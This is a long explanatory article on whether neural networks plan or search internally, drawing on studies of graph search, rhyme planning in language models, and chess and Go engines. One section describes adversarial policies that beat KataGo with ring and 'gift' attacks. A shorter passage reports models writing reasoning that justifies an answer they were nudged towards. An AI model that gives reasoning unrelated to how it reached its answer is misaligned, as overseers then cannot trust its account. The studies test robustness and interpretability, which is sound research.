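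Training became less reliable on larger graphs, even with well-designed data. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks 14 times for each graph size, from different random starting parameters. As the graphs approached 50 nodes, hardly any of the runs learned the task. Making the networks bigger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the amount of training needed had no clear relation to network size, which ranged from 0.9 million to 60 million parameters. Networks had the same difficulty when each link was a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

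Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, although they allow that much larger models might behave differently. Their conclusion extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, since their largest network was smaller than Leela's and hundreds of times smaller than many language models.

### What a given number of layers allows

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved how far ahead a transformer with a given number of layers can look if someone chooses its parameters well. For k layers, where k is at least 3, their construction has a horizon of

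horizon = 1 + 2^(k−3)

The network moves through the graph one node at a time. Before each move, it checks whether the goal lies within the horizon. With six layers, this works as follows:

1. The first layer brings together the two ends of each link.
2. The second layer collects the direct neighbours of every node, which gives a reach of one step.
3. The third, fourth and fifth layers each double the reach, to two, four and then eight steps.
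4. The sixth layer looks for an unvisited neighbour of the current node that has the goal within its reach.

The step to the neighbour adds one to the reach of 8, so the horizon is 9. Ten layers leave room for seven doublings, which gives a reach of 128 and a horizon of 129. If no neighbour qualifies, the network moves to any unvisited neighbour, or goes back a step if there is none. The check gives only a yes or a no, so the network may not take the shortest route to the goal.

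The formula gives a guaranteed depth, not an upper limit. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network solved puzzles of depth 20, well beyond the guaranteed 9. The construction assumes that the network gets wider as the graph grows, and that every token can receive information from later tokens, which ordinary language models do not allow.

The proof also doesn't show that training would find these parameters. Ma and Sojoudi prove a result about training only for a two-layer network with a hand-set first layer and specially designed training data. That network learns to search by writing down its steps, without the growing horizon.

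### What training finds

In *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026), Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tested what networks learn when training can't build up from easy puzzles. They used star-shaped graphs, with several branches of equal length starting from the centre and the goal at the end of one. The network has to name the first node on the branch that leads to the goal. All branches look the same from the centre, so the network can only guess unless it traces the whole path. They trained each network on puzzles of a single depth and gave no credit for intermediate steps.

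| Model | Date | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers | 2026 | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 2024 | Further training on the puzzles | 3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | August 2024 version | Further training on the puzzles | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 2025 | Further training on the puzzles | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 version | Examples in the prompt only | 7 |

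The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The last column counts a model as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4's seven steps don't mean that it solves such puzzles reliably. Without examples in the prompt, it reached five steps.

The networks learned in two stages. They first learned a local heuristic of naming any neighbour of the centre, which is right half the time with two branches and a fifth of the time with five. Each network then either found the full strategy and became almost perfect, or memorised its training puzzles and did no better than guessing on new ones. The second stage is hard because learning only part of the strategy does not improve accuracy. For example, a network that traces a five-step path back from the goal but stops after three steps still names the wrong node.

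The eight-layer transformer failed at four steps, although Ma and Sojoudi's formula gives a horizon of 33 for eight layers. The two designs differ, so the comparison is loose, but there is more direct evidence that training is the bottleneck. Large models trained on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five steps solved some puzzles of up to eight. So models could evidently carry out the longer computation, but training on the longer puzzles did not teach them to do it.

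This also helps reconcile the results with those of Saparov and colleagues, whose training data mixed shallow and deep puzzles. Xu and colleagues regard this mixture as a hidden curriculum. A network that has learned to merge paths of two steps only needs to repeat the operation to handle four.

When Xu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B deeper puzzles than it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were on the right branch but past the first node. The model seems to have traced the path back from the goal and stopped too soon. If it had relied on the local heuristic, it would have chosen a neighbour of the centre instead.

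These ceilings may already be too low for the newest models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

A network trained on shuffled graphs has little to learn except a general procedure, whereas arithmetic has many useful regularities that language models seem to rely on. Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of separate heuristics rather than a single algorithm.

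Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Its study, in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, analyzed a simplified stand-in for the network, whose components are called features. Lin and colleagues later used features in much the same way for chess. One feature in Haiku acts like an entry in a table of sums. It responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it promotes an answer ending in 5.

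The same feature was also active in text that wasn't written as a sum. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Such entries can also supply an intermediate result, so a set of heuristics can take part in a computation with several steps. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9, but they also activated other features that used the 9 to reach 27.

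Heuristics can also generalise widely if the task is regular enough. The last digit of a sum of two numbers depends only on their last digits, so a table of 100 pairs covers numbers of any length. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, last digits present few kinds of situation, so a ready-made response to each is easy to encode. A graph of 41 nodes with shuffled labels can take far too many forms for such a table.

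### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, using a forward pass for each. It could produce sensible text by picking each word to fit the words before it, but a good rhyming couplet is easier to write if the model picks the ending of the second line before writing the rest of that line.

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Two kinds of planning could be involved:

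- **Forward planning:** the model represents "rabbit" before it writes the second line, and this representation later causes it to write the word.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation also makes the model choose earlier words that lead up to "rabbit", such as "like a starving".

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires both and gives an example of the first without the second. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and write it two words later. But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was called, so the representation of "Austin" has not influenced the word before it.

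In March 2025, Anthropic reported evidence of both kinds in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the middle of the line changed as well as its ending. When they inserted features for "green", the model ended the line with that word, although it didn't rhyme. The same kind of change had no effect at other positions in the text.

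This resembles the substitution test in Sokoban, where inserting a future move changed what the network did first. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't examine.

### Planning one word ahead

Three studies in 2026 looked for the same abilities in models that anyone can download. The simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant", so the second word must influence the first.

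Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen-3 models from 2025 with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers then looked for features that represented the coming noun. Where a model had failed, they multiplied the activity of these features by five, and the model became much more likely to write "an". Setting the features to zero where a model had succeeded made "an" less likely. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", presumably because "a" is the default and a model can write it without planning.

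"Accountant" promotes "an" mostly through intermediate steps rather than through a direct association between the two words. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun's features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker.

Maar and colleagues found the same ability in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. These were versions of Google's Gemma 2 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (both 2024), and Qwen-3. When the researchers pushed a model towards a noun that takes "a", it wrote "an" less often.

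### Disagreement about rhymes

The two studies reach different conclusions about couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines, and the largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The largest model switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, and they count this switch as forward planning.

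To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second lines and those the models had written while being pushed towards the new rhyme. They then asked the models to complete both sets while still pushing them towards that rhyme. If the altered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the models should have reached it more often from those lines, but they did about equally well from both. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan rhymes forward but not backward. There were a few exceptions, mostly short phrases such as "in the night".

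Their analysis also suggests how the models rhyme without planning ahead. Near the end of the second line, certain features signal that the line is about to finish. These features direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line, which contains the sound it has to match.

Maar and colleagues steered the models with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations at one position near the end of the line, separately for two groups of lines with different rhymes. They then multiplied the difference between the averages by 1.5 and added it at that position in a new couplet. For instance, without steering, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

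Maar and colleagues then hid the first line, removed the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete the line. All 23 models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. They completed lines written under steering with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one. Maar and colleagues therefore find backward planning in every model, including Qwen-3.

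The conflict probably comes from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which may have masked a weaker influence from the middle words. Their method for finding rhyme features also missed many. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only the middle words could guide the model.

Their test is more sensitive, but it may also detect something other than planning. Lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to share subjects as well as sounds. Steering towards that rhyme might make the model write about darkness, which would make "night" a likely ending even if the model had not planned it. The middle words do seem to help with the rhyme in most of these models, but it's hard to say how much of this is due to planning.

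### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui asked where the information about the rhyme is when a model uses it. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion, and Llama 3 models (2024) with up to 70 billion. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, generally better in larger models.

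Patching, however, had a clear effect in only one model. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme, for example "fear" in place of "fright". In Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, up to 63% of the second lines then ended with the other rhyme, although the uncertainty range is 48% to 78% because the test used only five pairs of couplets. In the other models the effect was close to zero, so the information about the rhyme was present at the line break but the models did not use it there. A probe can therefore find information that a model does not use, and this problem also applies to the probes for the opponent's replies in Leela's network.

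Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in the large Gemma model to five attention heads, which copy information from the last word of the first line to the line break. When they changed only what these heads carried, 57% of the lines switched to the other rhyme.

In the other large models, patching worked only at the last word of the first line. It switched the rhyme in up to 74% of lines for the largest Qwen-3 model and 86% for the largest Llama. These models apparently go back to the first line's last word whenever they need the rhyme.

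This weakens part of the evidence for forward planning. Maar and colleagues mostly steered at the last word of the first line, because steering at the line break worked well in only two sizes of Gemma model. But changing the activations at a last word such as "wing" would also change the rhyme of a model that has no plan and looks back at "wing" only when it needs a rhyme. Successful steering at that word doesn't show that the model had chosen a rhyme early, so the evidence that the middle words lead up to the rhyme matters more.

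### A rhyme compared with a search

Choosing a rhyme in advance is at most look-ahead. It would be internal search only if the model also worked out several ways of finishing the line and compared them. The first line already determines the rhyme sound, and the model may produce a fitting word by association, such as "rabbit" after "carrot". It then needs only that one target and some words that lead to it.

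The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku had an alternative. But a model could rank the two words by how well each fits the first line, without considering the second line. A better test would make the favourite word hard to reach, for instance by forbidding the words that normally lead up to it. A model that compared complete lines should then tend to drop that word before starting the line, whereas a model with a fixed target would start the line and get stuck.

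The path-finding networks meet a higher standard because they check whether each branch reaches the goal before choosing a step. However, they can't write couplets, and nobody has shown that language models use path merging on ordinary text.

### Searching in writing

A language model can perform more sequential steps than it has layers by writing out its reasoning, because each new token takes another forward pass that can use everything written so far. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 60,000 layers in sequence. It can also write down a step, find that it leads to a dead end, and try another.

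Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers are enough for a complete depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back to try the next. In a simplified version of their mechanism, the node the search came from gets a score of 1, and every other neighbour of the current node starts with 2. The network subtracts 2 from any of these other neighbours that already appear in the written record. It then moves to the neighbour with the highest score, so it goes back only when it has visited all the others. The text serves as the memory of the search, and each forward pass has to choose only one step.

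Writing out the path made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Models that learned to write it from the goal back to the centre solved 20-step puzzles, the deepest tested, after only 20 rounds of parameter updates. The training text showed every step, so the models didn't have to discover the strategy themselves.

Saparov and colleagues had less success when they trained networks to predict the next step of a written depth-first search. Three layers were enough for every size of graph they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not make it easier. Accuracy here also depended on the training text. When the search had to go back past 15 nodes, the network was right 15% of the time, which rose to 87% after the researchers put random gaps between the steps in the training text.

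A model that writes out its reasoning may also search badly. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had models explore a hidden tree by choosing which branch to open next. The models received a rough estimate of value after each choice. Qwen3-8B, from 2025, found the best result about as often as a program that chose at random, and it did worse with its reasoning mode on. Further training on records of good searches improved it considerably.

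The written steps may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues mention experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. They describe this as backward planning, since the model starts from an answer and generates steps that lead to it. An investigator can test for this by changing a written step and checking whether the answer changes.

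### How complete an account can be

Saparov and colleagues recovered an algorithm that accounts for nearly every puzzle in a path-finding network with six layers. Nothing comparable exists for a large language model. Even for couplets, the three studies identify only a few features and attention heads, which differ from model to model.

In his update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studied the rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms. It tried to reach this by breaking the network down into components that people can interpret. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

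Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text reveals less about how they reach their answers. Lindsey's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

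## Testing whether learned judgement holds in new situations

Knowing how a network chooses its moves helps investigators predict where it will fail, but they still have to test those predictions. The easiest test uses new positions of the kind the network trained on. Solved endgames provide a stricter test because the right answer is known for every position. The next test uses positions in which the obvious move is wrong, and the one after that uses opponents trained to find the network's weaknesses. Changing the rules or the board takes the network furthest from its training.

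### New positions of a familiar kind

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network to imitate Stockfish. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, producing 15.3 billion training values. Their largest network has 270 million parameters. It estimates the value of each legal move in a separate forward pass and plays the move with the highest estimate, without explicit search.

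The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have relied on memorised positions. The overlap was larger, 14.7%, in a test set from ordinary games, because many games begin with the same moves. But the training games, test games and puzzles all come from the same website, so a network that had learned the patterns common in such games could do well on all of them.

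Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, with and without search. A value network without search picks the move that leads to the position it rates best.

| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
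| AlphaZero, complete | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, complete | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

A search of 400 simulations added 693 points to the strength of AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. The networks play well without search, but not as well as they do with it.

In fast games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' network reached a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Its tournament rating of 2299 doesn't confirm the lower figure, because the researchers set the tournament's scale to match it. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that online ratings run well above those from games played in person, and that nobody has tested networks of this kind in slow games. The gap of about 600 points doesn't measure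 how much worse the network plays against programs, because the two groups of opponents have separate rating scales. It does show that a label such as "grandmaster level" depends on the choice of opponents.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a network makes no serious mistake in 1,000 randomly chosen positions. If its true failure rate is r, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − r)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

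r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a network doesn't fail on any of 1,000 test positions, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.47%. For n positions without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that a network fails less than once in a million positions takes about three million positions without a failure.

Even a 0.3% failure rate can be too high. If a network has a 0.3% chance of failing on each move, independent of the others, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in a game where it makes 100 moves.

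A more serious limitation is that the result applies only to positions drawn in the same way. The failure rate is an average,

r = Σ p(s) · f(s)

where p(s) is the probability of meeting position s, and f(s) is 1 if the network fails there and 0 otherwise. An opponent can't change f, but it can change p. Suppose the network fails in one type of position, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of those in the sample's source. A random sample of 1,000 will miss this type 99% of the time. An opponent that knows how to reach it in every game will win every game.

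### Exact answers in the endgame

Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used these solutions in *On the Road to Perfection?* to check Leela on all 20.7 million three- and four-piece positions in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

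The policy network alone made 47,586 mistakes, a rate of 0.23%. With 400 simulations per move, it made 714, or 0.0035%. A version of the network from the start of training made mistakes in 10% of the positions without search and in 0.8% with 400 simulations. So the fully trained network made fewer mistakes without search than the barely trained one did with it.

Because Haque and colleagues tested every position, these rates have no sampling error, even when broken down by type of position. In the ending of queen against rook, which grandmasters find hard, the policy network failed in 0.25% of all positions but in 2% of drawn positions, which make up only 3.4% of that ending. The network also tended to fail more often in positions whose distance from checkmate was rare.

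This is what we would expect if judgement depends on practice, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply. But Haque and colleagues did not count how often each kind of position occurred in training, so this explanation is still a guess. A four-piece endgame is also far simpler than a middle game, so a low error rate in such endgames may not carry over.

### When the obvious move is wrong

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find positions where the natural move is wrong. The method compares a chess engine's evaluation after a shallow search, which stands in for a first impression, with its evaluation after a deep one. The score combines several such comparisons and gives the most weight to the depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution.

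Only 2.1% of Lichess puzzles pass the threshold for being counter-intuitive, so a network could solve the other 97.9% without solving any that are counter-intuitive in this sense. However, the method misses positions where the shallow and deep searches make the same mistake.

The number of moves to checkmate is another measure of difficulty. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4, the newer Leela network, on checkmates in positions from Lichess and required every move of the solution to be correct. Without search, BT4 solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

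Longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong, but this doesn't explain the whole decline. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the resulting positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, BT4 found the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four and 94% for mates in three. In p.b.'s composed problems, by contrast, greater depth didn't make the first move harder to find. The decline in BT4's accuracy fits a network that can look only a limited number of moves ahead, but longer combinations are probably also rarer in training.

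### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Miłosz and colleagues then trained BT4 further in several ways. In the self-play versions, the network played against itself without search and learned from how its moves affected its chances. The most successful of these versions also kept its move probabilities close to the original network's, so that it didn't abandon promising moves too early. Another version received a bonus for spreading its probabilities over many moves. For comparison, the researchers trained one version directly on solutions to puzzles that were not in the test.

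| Version of BT4 | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 60.0% | |
| Self-play, close to the original | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Self-play, bonus for spreading | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Trained on puzzles | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The Elo changes have margins of about 8 points for the self-play versions and 9 for the puzzle-trained version. The two self-play versions gained the same amount on puzzles, but only the first probably became a stronger player. The puzzle-trained version improved the most on puzzles it had never seen, but it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original and won 169. A network with a much larger bonus for spreading still solved 83.1% of a smaller set of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games.

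Miłosz and colleagues blame the loss of strength on training with a fixed set of positions instead of positions from the network's own play. Training only on positions with a decisive move may also have weakened the network's learned tendency to play safe moves, which protects it in quiet positions, but they did not test this.

A network can improve on puzzles while making more errors over a whole game. Suppose 2% of positions in a game resemble puzzles, and training halves the network's error rate in those positions from 6% to 3% but raises it in all others from 1% to 2%. The overall error rate then rises from 1.1% to about 2.0%. Puzzle accuracy is a good measure of how well a network finds a winning move when one exists, but an investigator who wants to know how well it plays has to test it in whole games too.

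The improvement from self-play was also narrow. Miłosz and colleagues looked at 6,840 positions in which the original network chose a wrong move. Its second choice was correct in 71% of them, and further training mostly moved these correct second choices into first place. It corrected none of the 390 positions in which the original network had given the correct move a probability below 5%.

### An opponent trained against KataGo

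The tests so far do not use positions chosen to defeat the network being tested. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a network, the adversary, specifically to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its parameters.

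The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the adversary surrounds from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, and losing it decides the game.

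KataGo lost all 1,000 games to the adversary when it played without search. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3% of games. It lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true loss rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

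The adversary is a weak Go player that amateurs can beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and then beat a KataGo program even after giving it a nine-stone head start. In a more conventional match in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo 2–1. Shin received a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Hong Kong report 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The Guangzhou report 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes how Shin kept the position simple in the second game to protect an early lead worth about 17 points. A match like this measures how strong KataGo is against good play but provides almost no information about rare failures.

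In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator suggests why rings cause trouble. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. An eye is normally false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it, but this rule of thumb can fail when a group loops back on itself. Wu thinks the network relies on regularities like this, and that rings are too rare in self-play for training to correct the resulting mistakes. If he is right, KataGo is applying a normally useful intuition where it doesn't hold.

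### Why search repeats the mistake

Search seems a natural remedy, since it checks the network's first impression against later positions. But the network also supplies the values of those later positions. AlphaZero's averaging works well if the errors in these values are independent. Suppose each value is wrong by the same amount b plus an independent error of typical size e. The average of n values then has an expected squared error of

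b² + e²/n

More search shrinks only the second term. Suppose KataGo's ring is lost, so the true value is −1, but the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning, a value of 0.98. The shared error b is 1.98, and b² is about 3.9. With e = 0.3, increasing n from 10 to 10,000 reduces the second term from 0.009 to 0.000009, while the first stays at about 3.9.

The search can correct the shared error only by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly, which for a ring may be just before the capture. A particular sequence of six moves is one of about 64 million. A real search doesn't spread its visits evenly, but the network's values give it little guidance here because they favor KataGo in every line, including the one that loses the ring. Once a simulation reaches the capture, the search starts to follow that line more often. This is probably why ten million visits helped KataGo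 somewhat without making it safe.

Haque and colleagues found the same problem in chess endgames, where the correct result is known. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy network gives the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% against 34.8%, but the value network gives the position after the king move a higher value, 0.146 against 0.105. Without search, Leela plays the winning move. With 1,600 simulations it plays the drawing move, and it returns to the winning move only after about 2,700. In another position, both networks rated a drawing move above the correct one, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the error.

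### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. A later version, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary. By the sampling formula, 50 wins put its loss rate below about 6%, but only against that adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network when the network used 4,096 visits per move.

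Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. For the first, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer. They then trained a new adversary against each finished program. The first row of the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

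| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids.

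The May 2024 version lost more often than the December 2023 version, even though it had trained on more ring positions. But it faced a different adversary, which built larger rings, so the higher loss rate doesn't show that the extra training made it worse. Loss rates depend on both the defence and the strength of the attack the researchers happened to find.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, it beat all the earlier adversaries in most games, and one new adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The transformer lost too, so the older type of network is probably not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself discourages exploration.

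In the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training defenders against known ones. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for examples to cover.

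### Changed rules and board sizes

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on part of the chess data of Ruoss and colleagues. They left out positions where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Because the network could choose illegal moves, they could test separately whether it followed the rules and whether it played well.

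| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's grasp of the rules carried over much better than its judgement. In the last row, it matched Stockfish's first choice about as often as random moves would, since White has perhaps 65 legal moves in a typical position of this kind. But with so many extra pieces, many moves may win, so a move that differs from Stockfish's first choice isn't necessarily a mistake. Puzzles are a fairer comparison because usually only one move is correct. The network found the full solution in 54.7% of puzzles with the excluded combinations of pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones, so an extra queen reduces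 its accuracy only slightly if the tactics are familiar.

Explicit search doesn't cope with every change either. It handles the shuffled starting positions of Chess960 well, and the network was weaker than search programs in full games. But ordinary Stockfish can't play the variant Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Stockfish is built to seek checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use a modified version.

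When Wu used KataGo to analyse openings on a 9 × 9 board instead of the usual 19 × 19, it kept changing its evaluations and refuting its own moves. He trained a copy on that size for several months before its analysis was good enough. The Sokoban network also needed an adjustment before it could solve a 40 × 40 level, although its planning procedure was sound. A network can fail on a new size because it has had too little training on it or because a signal fades, so such a failure doesn't prove that the network relies on stored patterns.

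Success after a large change is strong evidence that a network has learned something general. Failure matters less to someone who will only use the program under the original rules, for whom an adversary that follows those rules is a more relevant test.

### Whether confidence gives a warning

A program that makes mistakes could still be safe to use if it reported low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong. KataGo didn't do this in the games it lost to the ring attack. Wang and colleagues report that it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, its confidence could remain high many moves after its position had become hopeless.

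Good average calibration doesn't rule this out. Suppose a network predicts a 99% chance of winning in each of 100,000 positions. It loses all 100 positions where it has a doomed ring and wins 99.1% of the others. Its overall win rate is then 99.0%, which matches its predictions, so comparing only average predictions with results wouldn't reveal the problem.

In ordinary positions, a small gap between the probabilities of the top two moves is a more informative warning sign. When BT4 chose the wrong move in a puzzle, the median gap in probability between that move and the solution was 6.5 percentage points where further training corrected the error, and 24 points where it did not. A program could search longer whenever its two best moves are close in probability, which would catch many errors with a small gap but few with a large one. BT4's value output was less useful because, in positions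 where further training corrected the error, it typically rated the chances as about even although a winning move was available.

An evaluation that changes during a longer search may also be unreliable. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that deeper analysis left most of the main opening lines stable but greatly changed some evaluations in other variations. However, a steady evaluation can also be wrong, since with a ring it can stay at 99% until it is too late.

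A second program might detect errors that the first one misses. During their games, the adversary's own value network gave less confident estimates than KataGo's, and its estimates changed more slowly. But agreement between similar programs is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share a weakness. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs trained by self-play. People have since beaten both programs with the ring attack.

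A simple way to test whether the network's confidence predicts its errors is to remove the tenth of positions in which it is least confident and count how many of the errors disappear. If confidence were unrelated to errors, about a tenth would disappear. The investigator should run this test separately on ordinary positions and on games against an adversary, because a good result on ordinary positions is only weak evidence of a good result against an adversary.

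### A test plan

Before testing, the investigator should define what counts as a failure, set the acceptable rate, and fix how much search the program will use in practice. The steps below are ordered by increasing effort and strength of evidence, except for the last, which uses the records from all the others. If the adversary in step 5 fails, this is evidence of reliability only against adversaries trained with similar or less effort.

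| Step | What a good result shows | Result that counts against reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random new positions from the intended use, without any from training | The average failure rate is probably below 3/n after n positions without a failure | The failure rate exceeds the limit set in advance |
| 2. Every position in a set of solved endgames | The exact error rate, including in rare types | Errors cluster in a rare type, or more search turns correct moves into wrong ones |
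| 3. Positions where shallow and deep search disagree, each paired with a near copy in which the surprising move fails | The network responds to the details that decide the outcome | It plays the same move in both positions of a pair |
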